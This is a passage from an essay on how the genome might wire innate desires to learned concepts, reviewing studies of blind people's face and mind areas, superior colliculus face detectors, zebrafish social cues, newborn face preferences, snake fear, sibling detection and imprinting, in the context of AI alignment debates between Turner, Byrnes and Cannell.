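Turner uses the case of people born blind to argue against both fixed and relative locations. If the visual cortex learned to detect edges, then shapes, then people, and each formed in a reliable position relative to the last, a genetically specified circuit could check the place where the concept of a person usually forms. But Turner says that people born blind develop dramatically different functional areas, so their concept of a person should be somewhere else and the circuit would check the wrong place. Because blind people still care about others, he infers that the circuit either does not exist or is not an important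 cause of caring. Patel made a similar point to Sutskever, who agreed.

Turner is right about some of the cortex. In people born blind, the areas that normally receive signals from the eyes respond to other things, including touch and language. But the layout changes much less in people born blind further along the visual pathway, on the underside of the brain, where sighted people have areas that respond most strongly to faces, bodies, objects or places.

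Job van den Hurk and colleagues (2017) played sounds associated with those four categories to 14 people who had been blind from birth. Patterns of activity in this part of the cortex differed between categories, and were similar enough to those of sighted people that the researchers could use them to predict which category a sighted person was looking at. The result also held for the participants born without eyes. Apurva Ratan Murty and colleagues (2020) gave blind participants 3D-printed faces and other objects to explore by touch. An area on the underside of the brain responded more strongly to the faces, in about the same place as the area that responds more strongly to faces in sighted people.

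The concept of a person involves more than faces, but the brain areas that deal with other people's minds also seem to be in much the same place in blind and sighted people. Marina Bedny, Alvaro Pascual-Leone and Rebecca Saxe (2009) had blind and sighted adults listen to stories about what people believed or perceived. Thinking about the characters' mental states engaged much the same areas in both groups.

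Blind people are therefore a poor counterexample, because if their areas for faces and minds are roughly where other people's are, a circuit that checked those places would work for them too. Ratan Murty and colleagues also found that the face area had similar connections to the rest of the brain in blind and sighted people, and suggested that long-range connections help determine its position. The genome could specify such connections, but that would not mean it also supplies the area's content. Blind people still encounter faces through sound and touch, whereas Arcaro's monkeys, which never saw a face, did not develop the usual face patches.

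A deeper problem with the fixed-location proposal is that brain regions are far too coarse. In 2021, Kliemann and colleagues measured activity in cubes 2.5 millimetres on each side, each containing several hundred thousand neurons in cortex. A study at this resolution can show that people think about minds in roughly the same part of the brain, but not that the thought "Rita thinks I'm stupid" has a predictable place within that part. If the genome built a circuit that rewarded activity in the whole region, it would produce the wrong desire. Rita's contempt and her admiration both make the listener think about her opinion, so the circuit would probably reward both.

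The locations of brain regions are therefore predictable, but no one has shown that the same is true of the concepts that a desire for social standing would need. Turner's conclusion holds up better than his argument from blindness. A predictable regional location could still help a circuit that learned the rest, because it would narrow down the neurons to learn from.

### Controlling where a concept forms

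The technique that changed Turner's mind in 2024 suggests another way around the problem. A designer might choose where a concept forms instead of predicting it. When an artificial network trains, an algorithm calculates how changing each connection would affect the network's error. These numbers, called gradients, determine how the connections change. *Gradient Routing* (2024) describes a method in which the designer assigns a weight α to each link in the network's computation, for each training example, and multiplies the gradient passing through that link by α. A weight of 1 leaves the gradient unchanged and a weight of 0 blocks it. The network still processes every example normally, but only the chosen region learns from it. If the designer routes the gradients from all the examples about trees to one region, what the network learns from them should be in that region.

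A brain could do something similar if a chemical signal made one patch of cortex more changeable whenever a certain kind of event occurred. Turner considers it possible that the genome directs learning this way, but says it is unclear whether it can or does. In an artificial network, the designer has to specify which examples train which part. For the genome to do the same, some innate circuit would have to detect that an event was, say, social before the cortex had learned anything about social life. A face or a voice might be enough. But no comparably simple signal would separate snubs from compliments, so routing could concentrate social learning in one patch of cortex and still leave the desire with no specific concept to attach to.

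### Finding a concept by its examples

Turner's argument also assumes that a circuit can reach a concept only if the concept's location is known in advance. A commenter on his essay disputes this. Suppose the genome encoded a handful of images of trees. Once the brain had matured, some mechanism could run through the images, find the neuron that responded most strongly to them, wherever it was, and connect it to the reward circuit. The commenter does not think this literally happens, but offers it as a simple example of a general method in which the genome specifies a concept by conditions the concept must meet.

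Little information is required. Suppose that each of the brain's 86 billion neurons responds to one thing in a hundred, independently of the others. The chance that an unrelated neuron responds to all of six given trees is 1 in 100⁶, or one in a trillion, so probably no neuron in the brain would do so by accident. Ten black-and-white pictures of 32 by 32 dots would take up about 10,000 bits, less than two millionths of the genome's capacity. The pictures would only have to fit the brain's concept of a tree better than they fit any of its other concepts, without defining what a tree is.

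But real neurons are not independent. Those that represent plants, leaves or tall objects will also respond to every tree. To exclude them, the genome would need counterexamples such as bushes and lampposts, and the search would have to maximise a difference:

score of neuron *j* = (average response of *j* to the trees) − (average response of *j* to the counterexamples)

A simple learning rule could carry out this search without inspecting neurons one at a time. A cell might receive connections from many cortical neurons. If each connection strengthens when its neuron fires during an example and weakens when the neuron fires during a counterexample, the cell will end up responding mainly to the neurons with high scores. The cell must already be connected to the right neurons, and the search must happen after the concept has formed. If the concept later changes, the search must run again.

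Presenting the examples is harder, because the cortex can respond to a stored image only if something feeds it in along the sensory pathways, as though the animal were seeing a tree. If the brain instead waits until the animal sees a real tree, the stored images serve as an innate tree detector, whose signal triggers the strengthening of connections. The method then becomes a version of proxy matching, in which a simple cue labels a learned concept.

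Death and social rank have no picture that could be stored, so the conditions for abstract concepts like these would have to be relations to other experiences. The commenter suggested that death could be specified as whatever follows serious illness and pain, resembles dreamless sleep, and leaves other creatures unable to act. Turner replied that many of these concepts are inaccessible to the genome too. Another critic added that ideas of death differ widely between cultures, and that children often have to be told that death is bad and is not just a long sleep. If the aversion were innate, we would expect children to acquire it as soon as they grasped the concept.

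Cultural variation is the less convincing of these objections. As the commenter answered, the conditions only need to select the best match in each brain, and people who believe in ghosts still agree that a dead lion can't hurt them. Turner's reply is more serious, because a chain of definitions has to end in something the genome can detect. Pain could be such an endpoint, but illness and losing the ability to act are much less obvious candidates. The commenter conceded that people might fear death only because of other things they fear or want, but thought that some of those might be innately specified in this way.

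Turner accepts that such schemes are possible in theory. He compares them to alignment proposals that nobody can immediately refute but that would fail if someone tried them. He meant his estimate of 4 to 8 per cent to cover all such schemes together. He based it on his judgement of how such ideas usually fare, and did not show that this one fails.

Even if the genome solves the problem with stored examples, engineers might not benefit much. The commenter thinks the method probably works on many current neural networks, but doubts that it would keep working on an AI far more capable than people. Such a system might have concepts very unlike ours, so examples that single out one concept in a human brain could match something quite different in the AI.

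### What counts as specifying something directly?

Turner and his critics agree on more than their exchanges suggest. They all accept that genes influence what people come to want, and the commenter who proposed stored examples expects only a few things to be innate in this way. Much of their dispute is about what "directly" means. One reader complained that what one person calls a roundabout method, another might call direct specification, so he found it hard to tell whether he disagreed with Turner at all.

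In Turner's narrow sense, the genome directly specifies a response to death if it lays down circuitry that will fire when a person thinks about death and not otherwise. If it lays down a learning process and some simple rewards, and nearly every brain then develops such a response, he calls this indirect, however reliable the result. He compares this to the edge detectors of the visual cortex. Artificial vision networks reliably develop similar detectors without programmers writing them in, and Turner thinks the brain learns its detectors too.

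Some cases are hard to classify even with this definition. One reader suggested the genome could build a face detector, store the face a child sees most often, and link it to reward. Turner agreed that the genome could do this, but said it would probably not be locating the concept of family in the child's world model. The child would still grow up attached to particular family members because of a mechanism the genome specified.

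Another reader thought that "direct specification" was ill-defined and proposed replacing it with a measurement. Let *g* be a person's genome, *e* their environment, and *f*(*g*, *e*) the resulting brain. Let *h* be some property of that brain, such as how much its owner cares about status. One possible measure is how much information *g* carries about *h*(*f*(*g*, *e*)), and how much *e* carries. Another is whether it is easier to change the property by altering the genome or the environment.

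Answering these well-defined questions would not answer Turner's, because information in this sense measures how well differences in one thing predict differences in another. If everyone had the same genes for caring about status, those genes would predict none of the variation in how much people care about it, even if nobody would care about status without them. A gene that made all rewards feel stronger might predict much of that variation without referring to status.

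A third suggestion was to look for genetic changes with isolated effects. If a gene changed how people thought about seeking power and had no other outwardly observable effect, the genome would have fine control at the level of that concept, even if indirectly. The reader who proposed this test admitted that it would be hard to verify that the effect was isolated.

Even a positive result would not reveal the mechanism, which is what alignment researchers want to understand. A collaborator of Turner's replied that the two of them already accepted that the genome can make people more or less inclined to seek power. They wanted to know how it does so without access to the learned concept, because engineers might be able to adapt that mechanism for an AI.

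## Innate detectors for simple cues

Turner's argument does not apply to signals that come straight from the sense organs, so a genome can still wire a desire or a fear to a simple sensory pattern. A cue detector is a genetically specified circuit that responds to a pattern of this kind, such as a face-like arrangement of blobs or a dark shape expanding overhead.

Roger Sperry's experiments in the 1940s show how the wiring can form without experience. He cut the optic nerves of frogs and newts, turned the eyes upside down in their sockets and let the nerves grow back. Afterwards, the animals lunged downwards at food above them and never learned to correct the mistake. Each nerve fibre had grown back to the target for its original position in the retina. Biologists later found chemical gradients that explain this. Cells at one edge of the retina carry more of certain receptor proteins than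 cells at the other, and the target tissue has a matching gradient. A fibre's position in the retina therefore works as a neural address in Turner's sense.

A detector only has to combine these signals. A cell could add up the signals for darkening in the upper part of the visual field and fire when a dark edge moves outwards on all sides at once. Such a cell would detect most swooping birds without any concept of a bird, but it would also make mistakes. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes points out that an innate detector for venomous spiders will also respond to centipedes and harmless spiders, and will miss a venomous spider that looks odd and sits still.

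### The superior colliculus

Much of this processing takes place in the superior colliculus, on the roof of the midbrain. Its upper layers contain a map of the visual field. Its deeper layers turn the eyes and head towards a point in that field or, in some animals, make the body flee from it. The colliculus is good at registering where something is, how it moves and roughly what shape it has, but recognising an individual face from different angles depends on the cortex.

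The colliculus can nonetheless help to tell faces from other things. In *Short-latency preference for faces in the primate superior colliculus*, Yu, Katz and colleagues (2023) recorded from 222 of its neurons in two adult macaques. They showed the monkeys 150 pictures of faces, bodies, hands, fruit or vegetables, and manufactured objects, after matching the five categories for contrast, size and fineness of detail. Within 60 milliseconds of a picture appearing, about half the neurons responded differently to different categories, and almost all of these responded most strongly to faces. A computer could use the neurons' combined activity at that point to tell faces from other pictures with 80 per cent accuracy. Face areas in the cortex usually take 80 to 100 milliseconds to respond selectively.

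The researchers then silenced the lateral geniculate nucleus, which relays signals from the retina to the visual cortex, and the neurons in the colliculus largely stopped responding to pictures of any kind. The preference for faces should have survived if the colliculus had been detecting them through its direct connection to the retina. Yu and colleagues conclude that the face signal probably reaches the colliculus through the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to receive visual input.

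This is awkward for Byrnes's view that innate detectors cannot rely on the visual cortex. But the primary visual cortex is laid out as a map of the retina, and its cells respond to simple features such as edges, so its signals may be predictable enough for innate wiring. To see how much processing the task needs, Yu and colleagues simulated a set of edge filters and combined their outputs. In outline, such a detector reports a face when

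*w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*r*ₙ > *θ*

where *r*ᵢ is the response of filter *i*, *w*ᵢ is the weight given to it and *θ* is a threshold. The simulation told faces from other pictures about 80 per cent of the time. However, the researchers found the weights by training on labelled pictures, and the monkeys had seen faces all their lives. The study shows that a simple circuit could detect faces, but not that the genome could supply the right weights.

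Earlier recordings leave the same doubt. In *Neuronal responses to face-like and facial stimuli in the monkey superior colliculus*, Nguyen, Matsumoto and colleagues (2014) found that neurons responded faster to three dark blobs on a bright oval than to photographs of faces or to geometric shapes. In their review *Face detection mechanisms* (2024), Kobylkov and Vallortigara object that such neurons responded equally to upright and inverted patterns, so it may be premature to call them face detectors. The early activity of the neurons that Yu and colleagues recorded did distinguish upright from inverted faces, but only 59 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

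A preprint from the same laboratory, *Neuronal processing of facial expressions in the primate superior colliculus* (Yu, Katz and Krauzlis, 2026), reports that some neurons in the colliculus respond quickly to threatening expressions, while a largely separate group responds to fearful ones after a delay. If that sensitivity is innate, it gives the genome a cue related to how others feel, although an angry face is much simpler than someone's low opinion.

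### Zebrafish that follow dots

The best evidence that an innate detector can produce a social desire comes from zebrafish, which start to swim in groups at about two weeks old. Kappel, Förster and colleagues (2022), in *Visual recognition of social signals by a tectothalamic neural circuit*, placed three-week-old fish alone in shallow dishes and projected a moving black dot from below. The dot either glided smoothly or covered the same path at the same average speed but jumped forward every two-thirds of a second, roughly as a young zebrafish swims. The fish were strongly attracted to the jumping dot, but their attraction to the gliding one was too weak to be statistically reliable.

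The researchers imaged the activity of thousands of neurons while fish watched the dots. Neurons that preferred the jumping dot were most concentrated in one part of the thalamus, a relay station in the middle of the brain. On average, these neurons responded most to about 1.2 jumps a second, which is close to the rate at which a young zebrafish makes swimming movements, about 1.25 a second. They hardly responded to smooth motion at any speed. By tracing connections in an electron-microscope scan of a larva's brain, the researchers worked out a likely route from the retina to the optic tectum (the fish's version of the superior colliculus), then to this part of the thalamus, and on to areas that include the hypothalamus.

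Destroying cells in the tectum removed over 95 per cent of the motion-sensitive neurons in the thalamus, and the fish were no longer strongly attracted to the dot. The team then ran a more precise test, using a laser to destroy the small region of the thalamus where these neurons cluster. Attraction again fell sharply, but the fish still avoided getting too close to the dot and fled from looming shapes, so poor vision alone does not explain the loss of attraction.

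The neurons also appeared in larvae raised in isolation, so their tuning does not depend on having seen other fish. Unlike zebrafish, the simulated fish started with nothing social built in. The laser experiment was small, with seven treated fish and nine controls, and the wiring diagram comes from younger fish than the behavioural data. Still, several kinds of evidence point to the same circuit, which runs from an innate cue to a social behaviour.

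### What newborn babies prefer to look at

Researchers can't trace a human circuit in this way, but they can test babies who haven't seen much yet. Goren, Sarty and Wu tested 40 newborns with a median age of nine minutes (*Visual following and pattern discrimination of face-like stimuli by newborn infants*, 1975). The babies turned their eyes and heads further to follow a moving drawing of a face than to follow scrambled versions or a blank outline.

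Most psychologists ignored the result until John Morton and Mark Johnson's group repeated the experiment. *CONSPEC and CONLERN* (1991) reports that the group tested 24 babies at an average age of 37 minutes. The experimenter moved a head-shaped board in an arc around the baby without knowing which pattern was on the front. On average, the babies' eyes followed the face for 48 degrees, the scrambled face for 40 and the blank board for 21. The difference between the face and the scrambled face was statistically significant, but much smaller than the difference between either pattern and the blank board. A Canadian study of babies averaging 53 minutes old, cited in Macmillan's *Newborns' preference for faces*, also found a preference for face-like patterns.

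When Morton and Johnson's group instead measured how long babies looked at still pictures, they found no preference for faces at five weeks and a clear one at ten weeks. A single mechanism that gradually learned about faces would not easily produce this pattern. Morton and Johnson proposed that an innate mechanism, CONSPEC, directs a newborn's gaze to anything face-like, and that a separate one, CONLERN, learns what faces look like from what the baby sees as a result.

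Critics doubt that CONSPEC has anything to do with faces. *Can a nonspecific bias toward top-heavy patterns explain newborns' face preference?* (Macchi Cassia, Turati and Simion, 2004) argues that newborns simply prefer patterns with more elements in the upper half, such as faces, which have two eyes above one mouth. *Face perception and processing in early infancy* (Simion and Di Giorgio, 2015) supports this by noting that newborns prefer a scrambled face with most of its features near the top to a real face. But the preference for upright face-like patterns disappears if the patterns are made of light blobs on a dark background, and this change should not affect a bias for top-heavy patterns. Simion and Di Giorgio reply that reversing the contrast may just make the patterns harder for newborns to see.

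Fast learning could also explain some of newborns' preferences for faces, but not what babies do within minutes of birth. Damon, Laboissière and colleagues (2026), in *What can face preference in newborns tell us about their face representation?*, found that white babies two to five days old preferred adult faces to newborn faces, but only when the faces were white and upright. This suggests that they preferred the kind of face they had been seeing. But Hedrih (2025), in *Fetuses show preference for face-like patterns*, describes research in which even fetuses turned more towards face-like patterns of light shone through the wall of the uterus than towards inverted ones.

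Newly hatched chicks provide a cleaner test, because researchers can keep them from seeing any face at all. According to Kobylkov and Vallortigara, such chicks prefer face-like patterns but have no general preference for top-heavy ones. Kobylkov, Vallortigara and colleagues also recorded neurons in these chicks that responded strongly to a face-like pattern and much less to inverted or asymmetric versions. *Cortical route for facelike pattern processing in human newborns* (Buiatti, Di Giorgio and colleagues, 2019) reports signs from scalp electrodes that the cortex also takes part. Kobylkov and Vallortigara suggest that the cortex may only be passing on signals from deeper structures.

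The dispute matters less for Sutskever's puzzle than for developmental psychology. In a baby's ordinary surroundings, most top-heavy patterns that come close and move are probably faces, so even a crude bias toward such patterns would pick out people fairly well. The genome could specify that bias without any concept of a person.

### Is the fear of snakes innate?

Snakes are a harder case because it is unclear what the detector does after detecting one. On one account, it triggers fear directly. On another, the genome prepares the animal to learn to fear snakes quickly after seeing others react to them with fear. On a third, snake-like shapes only attract attention, which makes the animal more likely to be looking at a snake when something frightening happens.

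Michael Cook and Susan Mineka compared these possibilities in rhesus monkeys. Monkeys that had grown up in the wild were afraid of snakes, but most of those raised in laboratories were not, which is evidence against a fully innate fear. In experiments published in 1990, Cook and Mineka showed laboratory-raised monkeys edited videos in which another monkey reacted fearfully to a toy snake and calmly to artificial flowers. The viewers became afraid of snakes. Other monkeys saw videos edited to show fear of the flowers and calm near the snake, and became afraid of neither. In an earlier study, monkeys also learned to fear a toy crocodile in this way, but not a toy rabbit.

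If snakes differed from flowers only in attracting more attention, monkeys should learn anything about snakes faster. Cook and Mineka tested this by using the videos of snakes and flowers as signals for food, and the monkeys learned equally well from both. This favours a specific readiness to associate snakes with fear. It does not quite rule out the attention account, since a hungry monkey choosing between two signals has good reason to attend to both.

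Judy DeLoache and Vanessa LoBue (2009) found something similar in human infants. Babies looked longer at films of snakes when they heard a frightened voice than a happy one. The voice made no difference with films of other animals, and the babies showed no particular fear of the snakes. The result fits either a readiness to learn or a bias in attention.

Supporters of innate fear cite evidence from the brain. *Neuronal mechanism of innate rapid processing of threating animacy cue in primates*, a short review, argues that primates recognise predators through an evolutionarily old visual pathway beneath the cortex. It runs from the colliculus through the pulvinar, a part of the thalamus, to the amygdala, which is important in learning what to fear. Some neurons in the pulvinar of monkeys respond especially strongly and quickly to pictures of snakes. But *Investigating the hemiretinal asymmetry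 in emotion processing as a function of spatial frequency* notes that the pathway's importance has been hard to establish, partly because it lies so deep in the brain. A rapid response to snakes would fit all three accounts, because each requires a detector. They differ over whether the detector triggers fear, guides learning or directs attention. Cook and Mineka's results make a readiness to learn the most likely explanation in monkeys, though attention may also contribute.

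### Recognising a sibling

Unlike snakes, siblings have no common appearance, since one person's brother may look much like another person's neighbour. Yet people tend to be generous to their siblings and disgusted by the idea of sex with them. The genome can't build a detector for "sibling", but it could use events that usually happened to siblings in ancestral families as cues.

Debra Lieberman, John Tooby and Leda Cosmides tested two such cues in a 2007 paper in *Nature*. One is seeing your own mother care for a newborn, who is then very probably your brother or sister. Younger siblings can't have seen this with older ones, so for them the proposed cue is how many years the two lived together as children. The researchers asked roughly 600 people about their childhoods, how many favours they did for a sibling, whether they would donate a kidney to that sibling, and how disgusting they found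 the thought of sex with him or her.

Among people who had not seen their mother care for the sibling as a baby, both generosity and disgust increased with the years they had lived together. Among those who had, both were high regardless of how long they had shared a home. Lieberman and colleagues infer that the brain keeps a "kinship index" for each familiar person, an estimate of relatedness that the two cues raise. They add that years of living together predicted disgust even towards step-siblings and adopted siblings, whom participants knew were unrelated.

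These findings are correlations between self-reports. Someone who has seen their mother care for a newborn sibling is nearly always the older of the two, and older children often have to look after younger ones. That responsibility, rather than the sight of the newborn, might produce the generosity. Living together for longer could also strengthen affection without any mechanism for detecting kin.

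Unrelated children who grow up together provide a better test of the second cue. On Israeli kibbutzim, groups of children of similar age used to live together in communal houses. Joseph Shepher examined 2,769 marriages among people raised on kibbutzim and found none between two people who had spent all of their first six years in the same group. But each group contained only a few possible partners, and women often marry older men, so chance would produce few such marriages. When Eran Shor and Dalit Simchai later interviewed people who had grown up in these groups, many remembered being attracted to their peers and few described any aversion.

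In Taiwan, some families used to adopt a baby girl and raise her as the future wife of their son. The anthropologist Arthur Wolf found that these "minor marriages" produced fewer children than other marriages and more often ended in divorce, especially if the girl had joined the family before she was three. Poor treatment of adopted girls could explain some of this, but Wolf replied that adopted girls who married men from other families had about as many children as other women. I don't know of an equally simple explanation for the effect of age at adoption, although families who adopted early may have differed in other ways.

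Even if both cues work as proposed, a detector in the colliculus is not enough to use them. A child has to know which woman is their mother, and the brain has to keep a running record for a particular brother over many years, so both cues depend on learned representations of individuals. The genome may specify which events count and what effect they have, but it also needs a way to attach that effect to the right person.

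### Wanting the cue is not wanting the thing

A drive based on a cue detector differs from a desire for whatever the cue normally indicates. Let *s* be the state of the world, *x*(*s*) the sensory input it produces and *c* the detector. The reward is then

*R* = *c*(*x*(*s*))

If two states of the world give the detector the same input, they produce the same reward, even if one contains a fish and the other only a dot. Someone who wanted the fish would care about the difference.

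Evolution can correct a detector's mistakes only if animals make them and have fewer offspring as a result, so the input that triggers the strongest response may not be the real thing. Niko Tinbergen used the term "supernormal stimulus" for an artificial object that produces a stronger response than the natural one. Herring gull chicks beg for food by pecking at the red spot on a parent's beak, and Tinbergen and Albert Perdeck found that the chicks pecked more at a thin red rod with white bands than at a realistic model of a gull's head. In Western Australia, male jewel beetles try to mate with brown beer bottles, whose colour and shiny bumps resemble those of a very large female.

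The scrambled face that newborns prefer to a real one seems to be a human example. But Simion and Di Giorgio report that by three months babies prefer a real face even to a scrambled one with more features at the top. Something the babies have learned now guides their attention, and it fits real faces better than the original cue did.

A cue detector also can't explain why people react to things they have not sensed. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes gives the example of becoming nervous when somebody says that there is a spider behind you. A detector for small skittering shapes has nothing to respond to. The only relevant input is the sound of a sentence, and the word for a spider differs between languages. The nervousness has to come from the learned concept of a spider, which must somehow have become connected to the same reaction as seeing one. Similarly, someone who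 hears that a colleague praised them at a meeting they missed is pleased, although they saw no smile and heard no friendly voice.

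## Using a simple cue to label a learned concept

The brain could learn this connection from the detector. When a spider scuttles across the floor, the innate detector responds and triggers alarm. At the same time, neurons in the cortex represent the spider in whatever way they have learned to. Suppose a learning circuit receives signals from many cortical neurons and strengthens its connections with those that tend to be active when the detector responds. The circuit will come to respond to the learned concept of a spider, even when somebody only mentions one.

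The genome only has to specify the detector, which gets its input from the senses, and the learning circuit, whose output goes to a fixed destination. It doesn't have to specify where the concept is. Byrnes and Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and the brain, have each proposed a version of this mechanism.

### The short-term predictor

Byrnes sets out his version in *The short-term predictor*, an essay last revised in January 2026. He imagines someone on a golf course who often gets hit in the face half a second after hearing a shout of "Fore!" The person soon starts to flinch at the shout. A circuit that learns to trigger this flinch needs three kinds of connection to the rest of the brain. The *context* is a large set of signals that might help with the prediction, such as partly processed sights and sounds. The *output* is the circuit's prediction, which here causes the flinch. The *supervisor*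 is a signal that arrives afterwards and indicates what the output should have been. In machine learning, these correspond to a model's input, its output and the label on a training example.

In the simplest form of the circuit, connections from context neurons grow stronger if those neurons tend to fire about 0.3 seconds before the supervisor does. The next time they fire, the output comes early enough to be useful. The context can include any number of irrelevant signals, because those that don't predict the supervisor gain no lasting influence. Byrnes presents this as a toy model and expects the brain's real predictors to be more elaborate.

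A hardwired reflex could also protect the face, for instance by making an animal flinch at any rapidly growing blob. It would work from birth, whereas a predictor has to learn from hits to the face. But evolution could not have produced a reflex specific to the low ceiling of one particular cave. A hardwired reflex also couldn't use the knowledge that one is playing golf, because the genome has no information about which neurons will represent golf. The two methods are compatible, and Byrnes thinks the brain uses both.

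He also thinks that evolution will use supervised learning wherever it can, because it is faster than learning from reward by trial and error. A supervisor is fairly easy to hardwire, because it only has to be right in hindsight. For example, an electric shock is enough to show that freezing a moment earlier would have been appropriate.

Byrnes guesses that the predictors behind emotional reactions are mostly in the amygdala and neighbouring structures. Their outputs run to the Steering Subsystem along routes that the genome can specify, so circuits in the hypothalamus can use them without access to the cortex's concepts. Sometimes a predictor's output can trigger the innate reaction on its own, which Byrnes calls "defer-to-predictor mode". This would explain why people become nervous when they hear about a spider behind them.

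Experiments on fear show that an arrangement like this can work. Rats that repeatedly hear a tone just before a shock soon freeze at the tone. In 2010, Joshua Johansen and colleagues replaced the shock with light that directly activated neurons in the rats' amygdala, and the rats still learned to fear the tone. In people, the input can be much more abstract. Elizabeth Phelps and colleagues (2001) told volunteers that they might receive a shock when a square of a certain colour appeared. Nobody received one, yet the volunteers sweated more and their amygdala became more active when they saw that colour. These experiments support the idea of a predictor that draws on learned concepts, but they don't show that innate visual detectors train it.

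### Proxy matching

Cannell described his version in the comments on Turner's essay and called it "proxy matching". The proxy is a simple innate circuit whose activity correlates with the intended concept at some stage of the animal's development. A learned circuit comes to match the proxy and gradually replaces it. The proxy only has to fit the intended concept better than it fits anything else the young animal is learning about at the time, so it doesn't have to define the concept. Cannell suggests that a chick's proxy for its parents responds to large things that move nearby and stay around.

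Byrnes agreed with much of this when the two discussed their proposals, but they differed on what happens to the innate detector after the learned circuit has formed. Cannell thinks the brain should then rely on the learned circuit alone, since it should be more accurate. Byrnes considers that one possibility, but thinks the detector can also keep correcting the predictor throughout life.

Byrnes's *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* illustrates the second possibility with a sketch of young children's fear of strangers. He supposes that innate detectors register the presence of an adult human and cause fear by default, unless a predictor indicates that the situation is safe. When the child first meets a stranger, the predictor has no prediction for that person, so the child is afraid, and the predictor learns to predict fear around them. If the stranger stays and plays and nothing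 bad happens, other circuits eventually calm the child. The predictor then learns to predict safety, and its output prevents fear at the next meeting. The detectors respond the same way to every adult, but the child ends up afraid of some and not others. Byrnes offers this as an exercise and isn't confident that it happens.

Cannell was also more worried about faulty labels. He asked whether a system could learn to recognise cats accurately from a crude cat detector and a set of pictures of which only a fifth showed cats. He proposed that the cortex's world model makes up for the poor labels. The circuit would learn to respond to things that both set off the detector and resemble the examples the animal met during training. It could then reject a stuffed toy that sets off the detector, because the toy is unlike those examples.

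Cannell asked why the detector couldn't be in the amygdala, next to the circuit it trains. Byrnes answered that visual signals pass through at least one stage of random mixing before they reach the amygdala. A learning circuit can learn which of the mixed inputs are useful, but an innate detector needs inputs whose meaning is fixed in advance. He therefore puts the detector in the superior colliculus.

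### How a gosling might learn to recognise its mother

In filial imprinting, a young bird learns the appearance of an object it sees soon after hatching and then follows that object. Byrnes says goslings imprint 13 to 16 hours after hatching. He proposes that during those hours, the gosling's optic tectum responds to anything that looks roughly like a mother and sends a label to a predictor dedicated to recognising her. The predictor then adjusts its connections so that whatever the gosling is looking at will produce a strong output in future. These adjustments stop permanently when the critical period ends. Innate circuits then use the predictor's output to reward the gosling for looking at the object, staying close to it and planning to reach it. Byrnes finds this account plausible but says he hasn't read the research on imprinting deeply enough to know whether it is correct.

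A small calculation shows how the labels could work. Suppose that the gosling's brain has learned to represent two things, "mother" and "grass". Let *x*ₘ be 1 when the mother is in view and 0 when she isn't, and let *x*₉ do the same for grass. The predictor's output is

*y* = *w*ₘ*x*ₘ + *w*₉*x*₉

where the weights *w*ₘ and *w*₉ are the strengths of the two connections. Both start at 0. After each experience, every weight changes according to the delta rule, a standard rule for supervised learning:

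change in *wᵢ* = *η* × (label − *y*) × *xᵢ*

The learning rate *η*, set here to 0.5, controls the size of each change. The gosling alternates between seeing its mother on grass, when the tectum supplies a label of 1, and grass alone, when the label is 0.

| Trial | In view | Label | Output | Error | Weight of "mother" afterwards | Weight of "grass" afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | mother and grass | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
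| 2 | grass | 0 | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 3 | mother and grass | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.38 |
| 4 | grass | 0 | 0.38 | −0.38 | 0.63 | 0.19 |
| 5 | mother and grass | 1 | 0.81 | 0.19 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| 6 | grass | 0 | 0.28 | −0.28 | 0.72 | 0.14 |

At first the predictor gives the grass as much weight as the mother. Seeing grass alone corrects this. After three pairs of trials, the weights are about 0.72 for the mother and 0.14 for the grass. After ten pairs they are 0.96 and 0.02, and they continue towards 1 and 0. The rule doesn't refer to the position of the neurons that represent the mother, so the calculation would be the same if they were elsewhere in the brain, provided they were connected to the predictor.

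For this to work, the gosling has to see grass without its mother. If it always saw the two together, both weights would reach 0.5 on the first trial, and learning would stop because the output would match the label. Grass alone would then produce half the output that grass and mother produce together.

If a boot sets off the detector instead, the numbers are the same, with "boot" in place of "mother". The predictor has no information showing that the detector was wrong. Occasional random errors do less harm. Suppose the tectum misses the mother a fifth of the time and responds to bare grass a tenth of the time. With a low learning rate, the weights settle near 0.7 for the mother and 0.1 for grass, so the output is about 0.8 for the mother on grass and 0.1 for grass alone. The learned circuit distinguishes the two scenes more consistently than the detector that trained it, but it can't correct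 a mistake that the detector always makes.

The end of the critical period amounts to setting *η* to 0. Suppose this happens after three pairs of trials with the boot. If a real goose then walks across the grass, the output is 0.14, compared with 0.86 for the boot on grass. The tectum may respond to the goose, but its signal no longer causes any learning. If learning had continued, the gosling would have imprinted again on any large bird that spent enough time nearby.

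### Experiments on imprinting

Konrad Lorenz made imprinting famous in the 1930s with greylag goslings that followed him as if he were their mother. He believed that imprinting was irreversible and could happen only in a short period after hatching. Later researchers found that chicks that see no suitable object remain able to imprint for longer, and that some chicks can transfer their preference to something new after imprinting. Shinji Yamaguchi and colleagues (2012) found that a thyroid hormone starts the period in chicks, and that injecting it could allow them to imprint days after the period would normally have ended. This is evidence for the kind of innate control over learning that Byrnes's account needs, although the change is less permanent than in his sketch.

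The best evidence that an innate cue and a learned preference are separate comes from studies of domestic chicks by Gabriel Horn, Mark Johnson and their colleagues. They exposed some chicks to a rotating red box and others to a stuffed hen. Each group tended to prefer the object it had seen, but over the following day both groups' preferences shifted towards the hen. Chicks raised in the dark also came to prefer the hen without having seen either object, as long as they had some other stimulation, such as time in a running wheel.

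The unlearned preference extends beyond hens. Johnson and Horn found that chicks liked a stuffed duck or even a polecat, a predator, about as much as a hen, and that the preference depended on the arrangement of features on the head and neck. Giorgio Vallortigara and colleagues (2005) found that newly hatched chicks preferred points of light that moved like the joints of a walking hen to points that moved randomly, but liked points that moved like the joints of a walking cat just as much. In a nest, such broad preferences would still usually direct a chick to its mother.

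Horn's group then damaged a small region of the chicks' forebrain, the intermediate medial mesopallium. Chicks with this damage failed to learn a preference for the red box, or lost one they had already learned, but they still developed the unlearned preference for the hen. The brain must therefore need this region to remember a particular object, but not to detect hen-like things.

These results fit Byrnes's proposal, but they also fit a simpler one. The innate preference may only make the chick look at its mother, while the learning circuit records whatever the chick looks at for long enough. Morton and Johnson's theory of how babies learn about faces, which drew on this research, works this way. No signal would then have to label the mother, since the chick would learn about her just by looking at her. To decide between the two accounts, researchers would have to block the detector's signal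 to the learning circuit without changing what the chick looks at.

### Sheep and goats raised by the other species

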